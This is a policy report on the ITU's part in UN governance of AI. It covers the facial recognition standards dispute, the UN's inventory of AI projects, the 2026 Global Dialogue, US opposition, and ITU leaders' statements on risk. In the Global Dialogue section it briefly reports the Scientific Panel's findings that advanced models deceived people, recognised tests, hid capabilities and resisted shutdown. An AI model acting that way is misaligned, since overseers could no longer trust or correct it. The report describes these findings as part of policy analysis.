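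The critics worried mainly about the companies' commercial motives and about human rights. Segal (2019) wrote in *Cyber Week in Review* that the companies hoped to open new markets in the developing world, and that the ITU gave them a chance to influence the rules for new technology. *Chinese tech companies to shape UN standards on facial recognition* (2023) quotes Mehwish Ansari of the free-expression group Article 19, who said that there were "virtually no human rights, consumer protection, or data protection experts" at ITU standards meetings.

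Zhao, then Secretary-General, had already defended another Chinese company, Huawei, that year, while the United States was urging its allies to keep it out of their 5G networks. On 5 April 2019 he told reporters that "up to now there is no proof" for the concerns about Huawei's equipment (Miles, 2019, *Huawei allegations driven by politics not evidence*). He added that Huawei had to follow all security standards and that these would be "the same for everyone" (The National, *UN's ITU says no evidence Huawei 5G equipment poses security concerns*).

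Zhao's remarks are not evidence that he helped the facial recognition proposals. He was talking about the security of 5G equipment, eight months before the leak, and a Secretary-General does not approve standards. Some governments may still have doubted his neutrality after hearing a Chinese official defend a Chinese company.

The leak itself showed that companies had made proposals, which is how members from any country are supposed to take part. Defenders of the system usually say that members approve standards by consensus and that adoption is voluntary. A statement on ITU's page for the *World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA-24)* describes consensus as a source of confidence for innovators and investors.

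This reasonably answers the charge that one country can impose its designs, provided other members send experts who read the drafts and object. It answers Ansari less well, because consensus among engineers and telecoms officials does not include people who took no part in the discussions. Voluntary adoption also protects some countries better than others. Developing countries more often adopt ITU standards as policy, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*. A government with few engineers of its own may have no practical alternative to adopting them.

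The ITU is also considering an "ITU Mark" linked to its standards. The bureau has prepared only a draft concept, but if buyers began to ask for the mark, companies would have more reason to follow the standards.

It is unclear how many of the facial recognition proposals became Recommendations. The ITU has since paid for more delegates from developing countries to attend, awarding 713 fellowships between 2022 and 2025. Japan, the second-largest contributor to the ITU's budget, has funded training on AI standards in Asia, with more than 200 participants by the end of 2025. These programmes should make it easier for poorer countries to question a draft standard, but they do little to bring in human rights groups.

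Alexander thinks that open battles at the ITU between democracies and China and Russia over control of the internet are fading, though some disputes may remain. CircleID reported disagreements before the Doha conference over the ITU's role in internet addresses and network security, and the closing announcement did not explain how delegates resolved them. China also won seats at Doha on the Council and on the board that interprets the radio treaty. Chinese companies remain active in AI standards too. The lead contact for the Asia-Pacific proposal on AI safety used an address at China Telecom, one of the companies named in the 2019 leak.

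## What part does the ITU play in UN governance of AI, and what do its leaders say about AI risk?

The UN has no single agency for AI. Dozens of its bodies use the technology, and several help governments discuss how to control it. The ITU lists the UN's AI projects, shares the secretariat of the group that coordinates them, and helped organise the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026.

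### The list of UN projects

The ITU's annual report, *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence*, began in 2018. The ITU says it produced the first edition with 32 UN agencies and bodies, all partners in that year's AI for Good summit.

UN bodies describe their own work for the UN Innovation Network's *UN Activities on Artificial Intelligence* report. According to the 2021 edition, 40 of the 46 bodies contacted took part.

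| Edition | UN bodies taking part | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 33, including the ITU | – |
| 2020 | 36 | More than 260 |
| 2021 | 40 | 226 |
| 2023 | 46 | 406 |
| 2024 | 53 | 729 |

The 2024 edition of the ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* came out in 2025 and runs to 500 pages. Its foreword presents the "soaring number" of projects as a sign of progress. The ITU also keeps an online hub, which it says listed more than 750 initiatives by December 2025.

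The totals are a poor measure of how much AI the UN uses, because each body chooses what to submit and a small pilot counts as much as a system in daily use. Between 2020 and 2021 the number of participating bodies rose while the number of projects fell, but UN agencies are unlikely to have been abandoning AI during the pandemic. The 2020 edition was meant to help agencies work together and was "not intended to produce an exhaustive inventory", according to the UN Innovation Network's *United Nations Activities on AI*.

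Readers also can't tell from the list whether the projects work. UN DESA, the UN's economic and social department, reports that 84% of the projects in the 2024 edition were linked to specific Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, but those links only describe what the agencies were aiming for. Agencies also have little reason to submit projects that failed.

### The inter-agency working group

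A committee of senior UN officials set up the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI in October 2020 so that UN bodies would share information and keep their policies consistent. It has more than 50 members. The ITU and UNESCO jointly provide its secretariat, according to the ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*, which says the group became a "stable institutional coordination mechanism" in its sixth year.

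The group coordinates UN bodies and has no authority over governments or companies. It matters to the ITU mainly because the General Assembly later named it as a source of staff support for the UN's new AI institutions.

### AI Governance Day

In 2024 the ITU added a day on governance to the AI for Good summit. Lamanauskas hosted the second governance day, renamed the AI Governance Dialogue, on 10 July 2025. He said that more than 9,000 people were taking part, up from 1,500 a year earlier, and that 76% came from developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue* (2025). The 9,000 probably includes most people at the summit that week, since the ITU counted about 11,000 for the summit and the WSIS event together. The sixfold growth may therefore come largely from a change in who was counted.

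The meeting's main product was a summary called "Ten Pillars for AI Governance", written by the two co-chairs, Majed Al Mesmar, who heads the telecoms regulator of the United Arab Emirates, and Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI. The *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) says that they drew on the day's discussions, so the pillars are not an agreement among governments. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) suggested that the pillars "could provide a valuable input" to the UN's own Global Dialogue the following year, but it is unclear whether they did.

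### What the General Assembly asked of the ITU

The UN General Assembly created the UN's two new AI institutions in a single resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research and publish an annual report meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments and others discuss the report and compare their approaches. The panel and the dialogue cover only non-military AI.

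The resolution mentions the ITU by name only once, in deciding that the first Dialogue would take place alongside the AI for Good summit. It requests secretariat support from the UN Secretary-General, who must provide it "within existing resources and mandates" and draw on bodies across the UN, including the inter-agency working group. It also encourages all the UN's specialised agencies, including the ITU, to take account of the Panel and the Dialogue in their training work.

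In practice the ITU did much more. It formed a joint secretariat with UNESCO, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) and the UN Secretary-General's executive office. The ITU and UNESCO coordinated it for the first session, according to the ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

That leading role was temporary. Amandeep Singh Gill, who heads ODET, told delegates in July 2026 that his office would take over coordination for the second Dialogue, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the second Dialogue for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York.

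The ITU has even less of a role in the Panel's conclusions. *UN General Assembly Approves 40-Member AI Panel Over U.S. Objection*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that the ITU, UNESCO and ODET reviewed the more than 2,600 candidates. But the UN Secretary-General recommended the final list, the General Assembly appointed the members, and the resolution bars UN employees from serving on the Panel.

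### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports that more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants attended. The co-chairs' official summary gives lower figures, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Gill said more than 4,000 people had registered, so the higher figure may include some who did not attend.

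Six months of consultations beforehand had produced more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, meaning the skills, equipment and institutions a country needs to use and oversee AI. Most other groups put safety first.

The Panel had published its preliminary report a week earlier, warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio told delegates that there were still "no known technical guarantees that AI will follow human instructions, norms, or laws". He added that tests had shown advanced models deceiving people, recognising when they were being tested and hiding what they could do. According to Rudaw, the report also found that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down.

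Bengio and his co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), they thought recommendations would politicise the Panel's evidence.

Governments did not fill the gap with commitments of their own. The Dialogue ended in a summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who saw four areas of "emerging convergence". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets them out:

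- AI holds promise for development if its opportunities are weighed against its risks;
- countries need sustained investment to close gaps in computing power, data and skills;
- human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout a system's life;
- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of these addresses the Panel's warning that AI systems may not follow instructions, and none includes the bans that civil society groups had requested. The groups wanted the summary to include bans on mass biometric surveillance and on AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats, among other uses, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

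Tanner and colleagues report that several experts who met privately later that month saw reason for optimism, partly because the Panel had moved the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building and into safety. Others found the talks abstract. The experts also noted that the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more. The General Assembly can extend that mandate when it reviews the UN's digital agreements.

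If the Dialogue continues, the ITU may host it again. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) favours holding it alongside the ITU's summits, which would save money and bring in an established audience. But it calls for ODET to provide "robust independent governance safeguards" against undue corporate influence. That condition is reasonable, because companies sponsor AI for Good and sit on its Global Commission.

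### The American position

The United States, which sponsored Bogdan-Martin's re-election, objects to much of this work. At the ceremony that launched the Dialogue in September 2025, it alone pushed back, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In February 2026 it forced a vote on the Panel's members and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. Its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). Eight days later Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

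The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, to the Dialogue, where she spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

In July 2025, the week President Trump published a plan for light regulation of AI, Bogdan-Martin told AFP that the world needed "a global approach" to regulating it and that there was "an urgency" to this. Her position is close to one that her own government, the United States, rejects. She avoided directly criticizing the American strategy, according to Digital Watch's *UN urges global rules for AI to prevent inequality*.

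Any head of an agency with 194 member states has reason to avoid quarrelling with one of them, so this tact may not be due to her nationality. She does not seem to have lost American support over her part in the Dialogue, since she was still the US candidate four months later.

### What the leaders have said about risk

Zhao mostly spoke about AI as a tool for development. The policy research institute IISD (2018) reported that he told the 2018 summit that digital technologies, including AI, were critical for reaching the Sustainable Development Goals. In his foreword to the first UN activities report, he committed the ITU to building "a common understanding of the capabilities of emerging AI technologies". He left office at the end of 2022, when chatbots had just become popular.

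Bogdan-Martin has said far more about risk, and she sounded most alarmed in May 2024. She said that AI's risks, rather than its benefits, "keep us all awake at night", according to Amu TV, and warned that too few people controlled the technology. The next day she told the summit, "We've let the genie out of the bottle" (The Star's *UN* (2024)).

In a keynote in July 2025, she said the biggest risk was "the race to embed AI everywhere" without enough understanding of what that would mean for people and the planet. She ranked this above extinction, saying that "the biggest risk we face is not AI eliminating the human race" (UN News, 2025).

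She did not say that extinction was impossible, or even unlikely. The danger she preferred to talk about overlaps with the one she played down, because deploying systems that nobody fully understands is one way people could lose control of them. But she did not make that connection, and an audience could easily have concluded that the ITU's head considered extinction a distraction.

Her remarks in 2026 were milder than those of 2024. At the opening of the Global Dialogue, shortly before Bengio spoke, she called AI "perhaps the most consequential" transformative technology yet. She praised the UN for acting faster than it had on the internet and quoted Pope Leo on the value of dialogue. She mentioned no specific danger. Her statement in the ITU's press release was about the 2.2 billion people still offline.

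Later that week she told GZERO Media (2026) that the warnings about AI were real, but so were the opportunities. The interview covered jobs, unequal access, trust and security. On 9 November she told the Doha conference that countries needed help with technologies advancing faster than institutions could adapt, according to Xinhua's *Int'l telecom body chief urges cooperation to bridge digital divide* (2026). This is close to the Panel's point about safeguards, although she was speaking of emerging technologies in general.

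Lamanauskas has focused on participation. When he closed the 2025 governance meeting, he spoke of a "huge hunger" for inclusive AI governance, which he took to include access to skills and infrastructure.

A search found no remarks by Zhao or Lamanauskas on extinction or on losing control of AI. It also found none by Bogdan-Martin on loss of control, unless her line about the genie counts as one.

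The difference in emphasis was especially clear in September 2026. That month the Panel published a brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, based on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. On 21 September, Bogdan-Martin and the head of UNESCO argued in a joint statement that trust in AI will depend on whether countries and communities have a meaningful say in it. UNRIC, a UN information centre, lists both documents.

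Other senior UN officials have been blunter. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, warned on 7 September that AI could become an "existential risk to humanity" and impossible to control without binding rules and independent oversight (Global Issues' *AI* (2026)). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Dialogue that people alive today may be "the last generation able to set the terms" for living alongside machines. UN diplomatic custom therefore does not explain why the ITU's leaders avoid the subject.

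### Does the ITU underrate severe risks?

Chatham House gives a good reason for the emphasis on access. Advanced chips, computing power and AI capabilities are concentrated in the United States and China, so most other countries rely on systems they "neither develop nor fully control". They also have little influence over the standards and rules that will apply to those systems.

Access can matter for safety too, because a government without anyone who can evaluate a model will struggle to act on the Panel's warnings. Ressa told the ministers in Geneva that most of their countries could not yet test or audit AI systems, or govern them on their own terms. Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, described the lack of oversight capacity as "one of the least-discussed AI divides" (ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*).

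This defence works for training regulators but much less well for connecting people to the internet. Internet access may greatly improve people's lives, but it does not make any AI model safer, and it gives unsafe models more users.

No published critic appears to have accused the ITU's leaders specifically of neglecting extinction or loss of control, but Bengio has made most of the argument for that criticism. When the Panel's report came out, he said that science could not yet rule out catastrophic harm from increasingly capable AI, whether the systems acted on their own or people misused them, according to the United Nations (2026). The Panel added that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Governments can still reduce unequal access ten years from now, although people would be harmed by the wait, but they might be unable to recover from losing control of a very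 capable system.

The ITU's programmes are easier to defend than its leaders' speeches. The agency has no mandate from member states to judge whether advanced models are safe, and governments ranked capacity-building first in the consultations, so it makes sense for the ITU to spend most of its effort on capacity-building. It has also started some work closer to the Panel's concerns. On 9 July 2026 it announced a focus group on trust in the behaviour and identity of AI agents, which is to develop frameworks for people and autonomous agents to interact safely.

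But Bogdan-Martin could repeat the Panel's main warning in a speech without taking money from any of this work. Ministers who come to Geneva to hear about farming and health would then also hear the official responsible for the event say that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that AI systems will follow instructions.
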